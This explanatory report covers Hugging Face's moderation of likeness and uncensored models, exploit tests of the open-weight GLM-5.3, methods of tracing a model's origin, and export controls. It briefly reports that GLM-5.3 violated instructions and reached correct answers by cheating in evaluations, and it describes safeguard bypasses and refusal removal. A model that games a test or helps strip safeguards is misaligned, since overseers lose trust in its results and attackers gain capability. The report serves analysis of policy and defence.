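In 2023 Hugging Face removed at least two models that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. A co-founder said one was removed because it used software whose terms prohibited political activities, and because Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Joe Biden's voice stayed up. A few weeks before the removals, the company had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

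The evidence doesn't settle whether Hugging Face was trying to please the Chinese government. The company published a redacted request about one model and no request for the other. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether a government, the software's owner or an ordinary user had complained. If someone complained about models of Xi and nobody complained about models of Biden, a platform that acts only on complaints would produce the same result without any political motive.

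A line in a software developer's custom licence is a weak basis for suppressing political satire, which has a strong claim to protection. GitHub, a site for sharing software, received requests in 2021 to remove similar voice models under Chinese law and apparently refused to remove them worldwide. Gorwa and Veale doubt that Hugging Face should enforce licence terms when the rights holder has not asked it to.

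The co-founder's other reason is hard to reconcile with how Hugging Face acted in 2025. If impersonation without consent broke the rules in 2023, thousands of adapters imitating actresses broke them too. Hugging Face had acted against satire of a head of state, yet it left up models for making sexual images of women until journalists sent it links, and then removed only some of the models.

### What cooperation would require

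Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share hashes or other identifiers of models they remove, track where the copies came from, and tell each other about removals. To be useful, such a list would need to give a reason for every entry. Hugging Face could act under its own policy on an entry marked "Sexual model of a named person, made without consent", but not on one marked "Portrait of a real person, removed because a payment partner required it". The receiving platform should review any match, except perhaps when the file is plainly illegal everywhere. The platforms would also have to keep the list private, because anyone could use it with the archivists' website to look up surviving copies.

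Platforms also need a common form for notices. A person depicted in an adapter should be able to report it once and have the report reach every participating platform. Hugging Face has asked people to report models on its site or by email, which works poorly for someone who can't find the copies. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that set out what a complainant must show, such as how a model behaves or how people have misused it elsewhere. These would help when a moderator can't judge a complaint from the model's page alone. They would also help platforms meet their legal duties, since under European law a host can become liable if it fails to act on a sufficiently precise notice.

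Uploaders need a way to contest removals. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry claimed that it broke copyright law. GitHub restored the program after public protest and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. By September 2023 GitHub had offered legal help in more than forty cases. But American law requires anyone who contests a copyright notice to give their name, so someone who makes political satire anonymously may prefer to lose the model.

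The reporter could trace the re-uploads only because Wagner and Cetinic had collected Civitai's records before the ban. Platforms could routinely give vetted researchers such records, including lists of deleted models, and let them check whether removals are consistent. That would have made it much easier to establish why the Xi models disappeared and the Biden ones did not.

Little of this existed by late 2026. Hugging Face's public log of takedown requests listed ten in November 2023. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with others on a way to verify a depicted person's consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. But in September 2026 Wang and colleagues still described each platform as moderating alone.

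Outsiders were still finding problems in July 2026, when the campaign group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven would undress a woman on request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. The tools were applications on Hugging Face's own site, so the company could have switched them off. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in November the company removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones.

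### Mistakes that spread, and one platform's power

A shared list spreads errors as well as good decisions. When Wang and colleagues checked the automated system they used to classify models, about 12% of its "harmful" labels were wrong. That error rate is tolerable in a survey, but if platforms deleted files based on such labels, a developer could lose a legitimate model everywhere at once and have to appeal to each platform separately. Whoever adds a mistaken entry should therefore have to correct it on every platform that receives the list.

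Hugging Face would have the most influence over such a system. It had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep the site open to models from every developer, but that promise does not cover how it will decide disputed removals. Smaller platforms without lawyers or technical staff may copy its decisions.

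The same concentration makes enforcement easier. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, so it is unlikely to join a voluntary scheme, but it relies mainly on Hugging Face to store the files. If Hugging Face deleted them, many of the archive's links would stop working. Archivists could move to file-sharing networks that no company controls, as people did in 2023 with Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant only for researchers. Getting a copy would then take more effort, which is worth imposing for sexual models of real people. If Hugging Face removes a model that depicts Xi Jinping singing, it should have to give its reasons in public and let someone outside the company review them.

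## Modified copies of GLM-5.3 and how a model's origin is traced

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but similar copies stayed up. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, several models on the site still advertised offensive hacking, and the creators of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. The uploader of the removed model still offered another version of GLM-5.3 that rarely refused harmful requests, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others.

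Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. It then published all 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Within days, other developers posted versions modified to remove its refusals, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

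### What Anthropic's tests measured

On 29 September, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The tests measured how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants. Building an exploit takes more than finding a flaw. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) had explained that Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and join them into a complete one.

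The main test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards building an exploit. Anthropic used flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56. A gap of six attempts could easily be chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test.

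Z.AI had published a much higher ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it was 54.4%, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The two GLM-5.3 results probably measure different things. In its results for another Chinese model, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, counted the tasks in which the model reached each of several milestones toward an exploit. A score that gives credit for partial progress will be far higher than one that counts only finished exploits.

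Anthropic also ran 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal set of flaws in other software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, never succeeded, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had already judged those two models similar in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so Z.AI's open models went from no successes on this test to nearly matching Mythos Preview's rate in under three months.

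In a less formal trial, an expert worked with GLM-5.3 over the course of a day, spending less than an hour on it themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is the most worrying result because the model had to find the flaws itself and no fix existed yet. But it was a single trial led by an expert, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate or what a beginner could do.

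The 12% figure has narrower implications because an exploit for a known flaw works only against people who have not installed the fix, and a real attacker must also find such a target and avoid detection. But a low success rate offers little protection, because an attacker can try again, and one of Anthropic's exploits for a published flaw cost $20.40 to make. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit about 72% of the time. The true chance is probably lower, since a model that fails on a difficult flaw tends to fail on it again.

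Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells hosted models, so it had an interest in this result. Other testers' findings broadly support it. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity and put it about four months behind the best American models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, recorded the model succeeding in multistage attacks. In separate evaluations by Irregular, the model violated its instructions, so testers should check how it reached an answer before counting it as a success.

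Fasano and colleagues also measured how often GLM-5.3 would help a simulated attacker. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the 100% came from a copy whose weights someone had edited to remove refusals. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is partly between hosted and open models, since nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights. Blanco adds that the simulation did not run the code, so it measured how often the model would help, not whether the attacks would have worked.

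By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose commentary Blanco summarises, took this as a sign that the release had changed little. This is weak evidence, because only five or six weeks had passed and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Lambert himself expects it to take years to know the release's real effect.

### Whether a model without refusals is an attack tool

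In July 2026, before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, Hugging Face already hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2% of the three million models on the site. Uploaders chose the tags, so the count leaves out modified models that weren't tagged. It also includes models too weak to help an attacker.

According to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks platforms' terms, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. This wording fits a virus better than a language model, which can write malicious code but has many other uses. Hugging Face may also moderate models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the company has not defined its criteria.

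Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". People who test their own networks for weaknesses need models that will discuss attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when a commercial model refused to help it respond to a break-in. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, answered that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished product to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research showed that a small part of a model's internal machinery can control whether it refuses, said he felt "a bit torn".

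Woodward's distinction is the useful one because the added risk depends on who downloads the copy. Anthropic's team removed GLM-5.3's refusals at its first attempt, spending about $4,400 on computing. The refusal rate on three standard tests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and the model lost almost none of its ability. An organised criminal group could easily pay for that. A free download makes a real difference to somebody with neither the money nor the skill, though less than it would if the official version were hard to trick.

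Hugging Face therefore had a good reason to remove a model whose name advertised attacks, and honest security testers lost little when it did. But uploaders can easily avoid this rule by posting the same weights under an innocuous name, as people did with the likeness models that Civitai had banned. To apply any policy evenly, Hugging Face would need to recognise copies of GLM-5.3 whatever their names.

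### Three copies of one model

Suppose three people download GLM-5.3 and each upload a copy under a new name. The first leaves the files unchanged. The second compresses the model by storing every weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The third trains it further on hacking exercises. Several kinds of evidence can show a model's provenance, meaning where it came from, but they don't all work for the same copies.

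| Method | Exact copy | Compressed copy | Further-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Matches | No match | No match |
| Developer's signature, if there is one | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Parent named on the model's page | Only if the uploader names it | Only if the uploader names it | Only if the uploader names it |
| Comparison of weights | Matches | Matches after conversion | Usually matches |
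| Comparison of answers | Matches | Usually matches | Often matches, less so after heavy training |

### Hashes and signatures

Most platforms compute hashes with SHA-256, which turns the word "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nothing in the two codes shows that the inputs differ by only one letter. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is almost certain proof that two files are identical. A platform can look up a new file's hash in a list within a fraction of a second, so this check takes far less computation than any other.

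Comparing file hashes finds only exact copies of a model. At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.3 would take up about 640 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would reduce it to about 160 gigabytes and change the hash of every file. The hashes can also change by accident even if every weight stays the same, because developers split a large model into many files and another program may split it at different points.

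A platform can catch more copies of a model by hashing each of its hundreds of weight tables separately. If an edit alters only some tables, the rest still match the original. Unaltered tables also match when the weights have been split into files differently. The method fails when further training changes every table, or when someone deliberately alters one number in each.

A digital signature shows who published a file. The developer makes a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It then signs a list of its files' hashes with the secret key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the list is genuine, then compare their own files' hashes with it. Nobody can produce a valid signature for altered files without the secret key.

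After Microsoft deleted the official Mage-Flow pages, people used a mirror on Hugging Face that listed hashes, but the mirror's uploader had written the list. If Microsoft had published a signed list, users with a reliable copy of its public key could have checked the files without trusting the uploader. The signature would also have stayed valid after the withdrawal. A developer can publish a notice that it no longer endorses a release, but only people who look for the notice will see it.

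Neither the compressed copy of GLM-5.3 nor the further-trained one has a valid signature from Z.AI, so a user can tell that Z.AI did not publish those files. This does not mean that anyone has tampered with them, since thousands of people compress models for good reasons. These people could sign their own versions and state which model they started from. A false statement could then at least be traced to the holder of a particular key.

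### The parent named on the page

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from. When they do so honestly, a platform can follow these links from parent to child and find derivatives that share no hash with the original. The links also record information that no statistical test can provide, such as whether the uploader meant to compress the model or retrain it.

In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker traced the parent models that uploaders had declared across 760,460 models in July 2024. In 2,501 cases the declared parent matched no known model, perhaps because its owner had renamed it, deleted it or made it private. In another 675 cases a model was listed as its own parent. Uploaders refer to parents by name, although every model on the site has a unique identifier that would stay the same if the model were renamed.

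Model names can cause confusion even when uploaders are honest. Stalnaker found 16,477 references that left out the owner of the parent model. A page that lists the parent as "roberta-base" probably means Facebook's language model, but 39 other models had the same name. Hugging Face could fix much of this by having uploaders pick the parent from a menu and recording its identifier, and by rejecting any model listed as its own parent.

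Stalnaker also could not read the pages of 7,258 models through Hugging Face's standard software interface, nearly always because download gates required users to accept terms first. The GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader left online in October has such a gate. Hugging Face can access gated models on its own site, but outside researchers who scan it automatically may miss them.

Missing declarations also distort research on who uses which model. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, traced each model through its listed parents to the earliest one and credited the downloads to that model's developer. It followed the first parent if a page listed several, and credited the uploader if the page listed none. Somebody who hides a model's parent therefore appears in such statistics as its creator.

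This matters more as fewer people download models directly from their developers. The same study describes the growth of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models. One group that republishes models for use on personal computers accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any other publisher. The intermediary's page may be a user's only record of where the model came from.

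### Comparing the weights

A statistical test can identify a derivative even if its uploader doesn't disclose the original model. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained this way by different companies end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn the same things. Compression and further training start from the finished weights and usually change each one only slightly.

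Cosine similarity is a common way to measure this. It multiplies each weight in one model by the corresponding weight in the other, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of both sets. The result is 1 when the two sets are in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. Here is the calculation for five invented weights:

| Version | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
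| Original | 0.31, −0.12, 0.06, 0.90, −0.47 | 1 |
| Compressed (rounded to one decimal place) | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 | 0.999 |
| Further trained | 0.33, −0.15, 0.06, 0.88, −0.45 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | −0.52, 0.28, 0.71, 0.05, −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Original in reverse order | −0.47, 0.90, 0.06, −0.12, 0.31 | −0.44 |

A similarity of 0.999 across a million weights could not plausibly arise by chance, because random sets of that size that vary around zero typically have a similarity of about 0.001, positive or negative. Comparing only five weights would prove nothing, since random sets that small often have a similarity above 0.4 or below -0.4.

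The last row of the table shows how someone could hide a copy by shuffling the model's internal units. If each unit's connections move with it, the shuffled model behaves exactly like the original but looks unrelated in a simple comparison of weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property to build a test with a known false-positive rate. The test shuffles the units of one model many times and compares each shuffled version with the other model. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the original version should be no more similar to the other model than the shuffled versions are. With 99 shuffles, the original version of an independent model has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar, so counting that result as a match gives a false-positive rate of 1%. More shuffles allow a lower rate.

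Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every pair with a shared origin. They still worked after one of the models had gone through a lot of further training. Another version, designed for deliberately disguised copies, first works out which units in the two models correspond. It can even find single layers that one model took from another, but unlike the original tests, it doesn't give an exact false-positive rate. A sample of 21 models is also small, and a platform would want to see results for compressed copies of very large models before deleting anything based on such a test.

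### Comparing the answers

A tester who cannot get the models' files can still compare their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next word or piece of a word. The test then checks whether the suspected derivative matches its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. If a suspect matched GLM-5.3 on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and no unrelated model matched GLM-5.3 on more than 450, the suspect and GLM-5.3 would probably share an origin.

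A test that uses only models' answers identified between 80% and 90% of the derived models in a sample of more than 600. Of the models it flagged as derived, 90% to 95% were. The largest model in the sample had four billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is eighty times that size. The method should still work on a model that large because it needs only the answers, but its error rates might be different.

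A platform also can't predict its share of false alarms from those figures alone, because the share depends on how rare real derivatives are. Suppose 1,000 of Hugging Face's three million models descend from GLM-5.3, and a test finds 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 850 derivatives and almost 30,000 unrelated models, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. If the platform first narrowed the search to 5,000 models of a similar design, including all 1,000 derivatives, the same test would flag 850 derivatives and about 40 other models. Statistical tests are therefore better suited to checking a suspected derivative than to searching a whole site.

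A model can also give answers similar to GLM-5.3's because its developer trained it on text that GLM-5.3 generated, even though no weights were copied. Whether such a model counts as a derivative depends partly on the definition, but a platform should not treat it as a re-upload. If the files are available, comparing the weights can distinguish it from a copy.

### What a platform can do with a match

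Identical re-uploads are the easiest to stop. When Hugging Face removes a model, it can keep the files' hashes and automatically block any upload that matches. It could also share the hashes with other platforms, as researchers suggested after Civitai's ban. To find altered copies, it can narrow the search by declared parent, size and design, then compare weights. A person should review the results, because a match with GLM-5.3 shows only that a model descends from it, and most descendants of a popular model are harmless.

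For the same reason, no provenance test can show whether a model is dangerous. The official GLM-5.3 would pass every check in this section, yet it built exploits in Anthropic's tests. A compressed copy for translating poetry and a copy trained for cyberattacks would both match it. To tell them apart, someone has to test what each copy can do and what it refuses. That takes far more time than looking up a hash, so platforms should use provenance to decide which models to test.

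Users need warnings as well, because a harmful change to a model can be small. Someone could train a compressed copy to insert flaws into the code it writes, and its weights would still be almost identical to the original's, so a high similarity score is no reason to trust the file. Compressed copies can often be checked more reliably if the uploader states which program and settings they used. Another person can then repeat the conversion on the official files and compare hashes. A match would show that the uploader had changed nothing else. This works less well for copies that were trained further, because repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same result.

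Provenance can also help establish who is responsible for what when a modified copy causes harm. The copy's origin shows that Z.AI supplied the underlying ability, and a signature or account record may show who removed the refusals. The MIT licence allowed that person to modify the model, so descent from GLM-5.3 alone does not prove that they broke any rule. Evidence of origin is more useful when the original licence forbade the use or when an uploader has denied copying.

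All these methods require access to the model's files or its answers. Comparing answers extends the search beyond repositories, because an investigator could question a paid hacking service and find that it runs on GLM-5.3. The operator could hinder this by blocking unusual requests or altering the answers. If someone runs the model on their own computer, investigators have no file to hash and no service to question, and the code that person uses in an attack will seldom reveal which model wrote it.

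## United States export controls on hosted and published models

Governments can try to restrict a model before it spreads by using export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it supplies certain goods or technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied these controls to two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide that night. The department had taken the opposite approach in a rule it wrote in January 2025, which controlled the movement of unpublished weights but not hosted access.

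### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Both models were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

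Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and it turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. If its account is accurate, though, the order removed very little marginal risk, because anyone could get the same help from other public models.

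The government then relaxed the order in steps. By 26 June it had allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and had also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and that access returned on 1 July.

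Anthropic could end access in an evening, restore it to chosen customers two weeks later, and restore it to everyone after nineteen days because users reached the models only through servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in May, the letter would not have affected downloaded copies, and a list of trusted users would have been pointless because nobody else would have lost access.

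Foreign customers noticed how quickly the models were withdrawn. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order led these customers to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. Z.AI must have been preparing the model for much longer than a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. But the advertised advantage was real, because customers who have the weights can keep running the model even if the government orders its developer to withdraw it.

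The order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models because up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born.

### Whether an answer from a server is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals.

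Using a hosted model may not be an export at all. American law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But the company must release the technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The department's earlier guidance also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

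The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A rival could obtain many of the model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude the version of a program that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export. That seems right for ordinary users but less convincing for a competitor that sends millions of questions in order to copy the model. A narrower order could have dealt with such customers.

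A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls eight days later, so the case may never settle the question.

According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to a model's weights probably does release the technology. US export law therefore applies more clearly to the weights than to hosted access, although hosted access is far easier to cut off.

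### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The government had tried to control model weights seventeen months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

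The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for ability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because companies around the world already stored them and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control would have been ineffective. Above the threshold, it worried about diversion. Anyone can copy weights with basic equipment, and the bureau judged that further spread would be hard to stop after even one diversion.

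Sending controlled weights abroad would usually have required a licence, which the bureau intended to refuse for most countries. Companies based in the United States or eighteen partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could store the weights in many other countries without a licence if they met security standards. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the rule also applied to closed weights produced abroad, including by foreign developers, in facilities that used controlled American chips, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights.

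One of the security standards for keeping weights private required a data centre to limit how quickly information could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the centre could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model of about 640 gigabytes, the size of GLM-5.3, the six-month threshold is about 41 kilobytes per second.

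The rule imposed no new limits on using these models through apps or other hosted services. It also exempted foreign employees of American companies from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The June 2026 order restricted both.

Two further exemptions concerned open models. The first covered published weights, regardless of how much compute the developer had used. The second covered models made by fine-tuning an open model with a relatively small amount of extra compute. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the second exemption covered virtually all derivatives, because fine-tuning typically takes so little compute.

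The second exemption was for closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal such a model when a stronger one was free. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would decide which models qualified. The limit rose whenever somebody published a stronger open model. In September 2026, a closed American model that the two bodies judged weaker than GLM-5.3 would have needed no licence under this exemption, even though GLM-5.3 was Chinese.

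"Weaker" is hard to define. A closed model could be worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at helping someone make a pathogen, so a thief would still have a reason to steal it. A separate comparison for each dangerous ability would have worked better than a single ranking.

The rule took formal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Later accounts differ on the rule's status. Harvard Law Review writes that the bureau rescinded it, while Reddie writes that the bureau was not enforcing the licence requirement in June 2026. Chris McGuire, a technology-policy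 analyst, told ChinaTalk the same thing as Reddie. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June order the first American export control applied to an AI model, which is fair if they mean the first that a company had to obey.

### Why publication ends the control

Published weights are exempt because American export regulations do not apply to published technology or software, so nobody needs a licence to send them abroad. Under section 734.7, technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website.

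Published models are exempt partly because licensing their export would do little to restrict access. If Commerce required a licence to send GLM-5.3 to Iran, American exporters who obeyed the law would have to apply for one, but Iranian users could still download the files from a Chinese site. The exemption also reflects the constitutional protection of speech, which limits the government's power to restrict publication.

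The condition that recipients be free to share the technology affects gated releases. A developer that gives weights to twenty vetted laboratories under contracts that forbid sharing has not published them. It is less clear whether a model counts as published when anyone can download it after ticking a box but the licence restricts redistribution.

The bureau needed a separate reason to let developers publish weights in the first place, because a licence requirement could still make a difference before others have them. It judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also wanted small research groups to be able to study models, and noted that small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on open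 weights.

That judgment could change as open models improve. GLM-5.3's results in Anthropic's exploit tests weaken the case for letting every developer publish without review, but a licence would still not be useful for weights that are already public.

### Where controls can still act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", places where many users depend on a few suppliers, so a government can affect all the users by regulating the suppliers.

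R Street takes the stricter view that export controls work only at physical chokepoints. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be, but they can't do this with software. The June order is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint even though no goods crossed a border. An open-weight model has no single set of servers, but it depends on chips, a developer, repositories and cloud companies. Copies on foreign mirrors weaken control over some of these much more than others.

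Chip controls act before there is a model to copy, so mirrors don't weaken them. The bureau wrote in 2025 that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, so restricting them could delay a dangerous model wherever its developer planned to publish it. But chip controls also hold back harmless models, and some companies get around them. The bureau itself cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

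Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that three years of chip controls failed to create a lasting gap. They note that Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That figure reflects price and convenience as much as ability, and it can't show how good the Chinese models would have been if their developers could have bought unlimited chips.

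Access to chips still matters after a model is published, because running a large model requires expensive hardware. The cost may stop a hobbyist, but an organised group could buy or rent the hardware.

The developer is a good point of control until it publishes a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not they plan to release its weights. A review before release could prevent mirrors from appearing at all. However, a licence that bound only American developers would not have covered any of the capable open-weight models that Hedlin names as examples (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8), because all of them are Chinese.

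One objection, published in Just Security, is that any export control on open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, while people inside the United States could still misuse the models. This is a strong argument against licensing each download, but a much weaker one against a single review before release, after which the developer either publishes the model for everyone or keeps it closed.

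Repositories are a weaker point of control. The American government could perhaps make Hugging Face remove a model, but it would need a legal basis other than the export regulations, which no longer apply to published weights. Users could also move to a repository abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. At one gigabit per second, GLM-5.3's 640 gigabytes take about 85 minutes to copy, so a foreign mirror could be ready before the government issued an order. Removal would still deter some casual users, as Civitai's ban probably did, but it would have little effect on foreign governments or criminal groups, the users export controls most need to stop.

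Controls on cloud companies are more promising. A person who downloads a large model from a mirror may still need to rent processors, and an American cloud company can check its customers and refuse those the government has listed. But the Diffusion Rule left validated data centres free to rent out computing for running models, and its guidelines said this would change only if the United States put equivalent limits on domestic computing. Customers could turn to cloud companies in other countries, so a control would work much better if the main chip-owning countries adopted it together.

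Khawam's general claim therefore holds for only some chokepoints once foreign mirrors are considered. Controls on chips and cloud computing can make a model slower to build or more expensive to run, and a review can stop a domestic developer from publishing it.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the strongest open models come from China, so Chinese rules on publication could have more effect than American ones. Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. That month President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a speech, which many people took as a promise to keep releasing models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that the speech also called for security and control. Webster judged in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance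 openness and control.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

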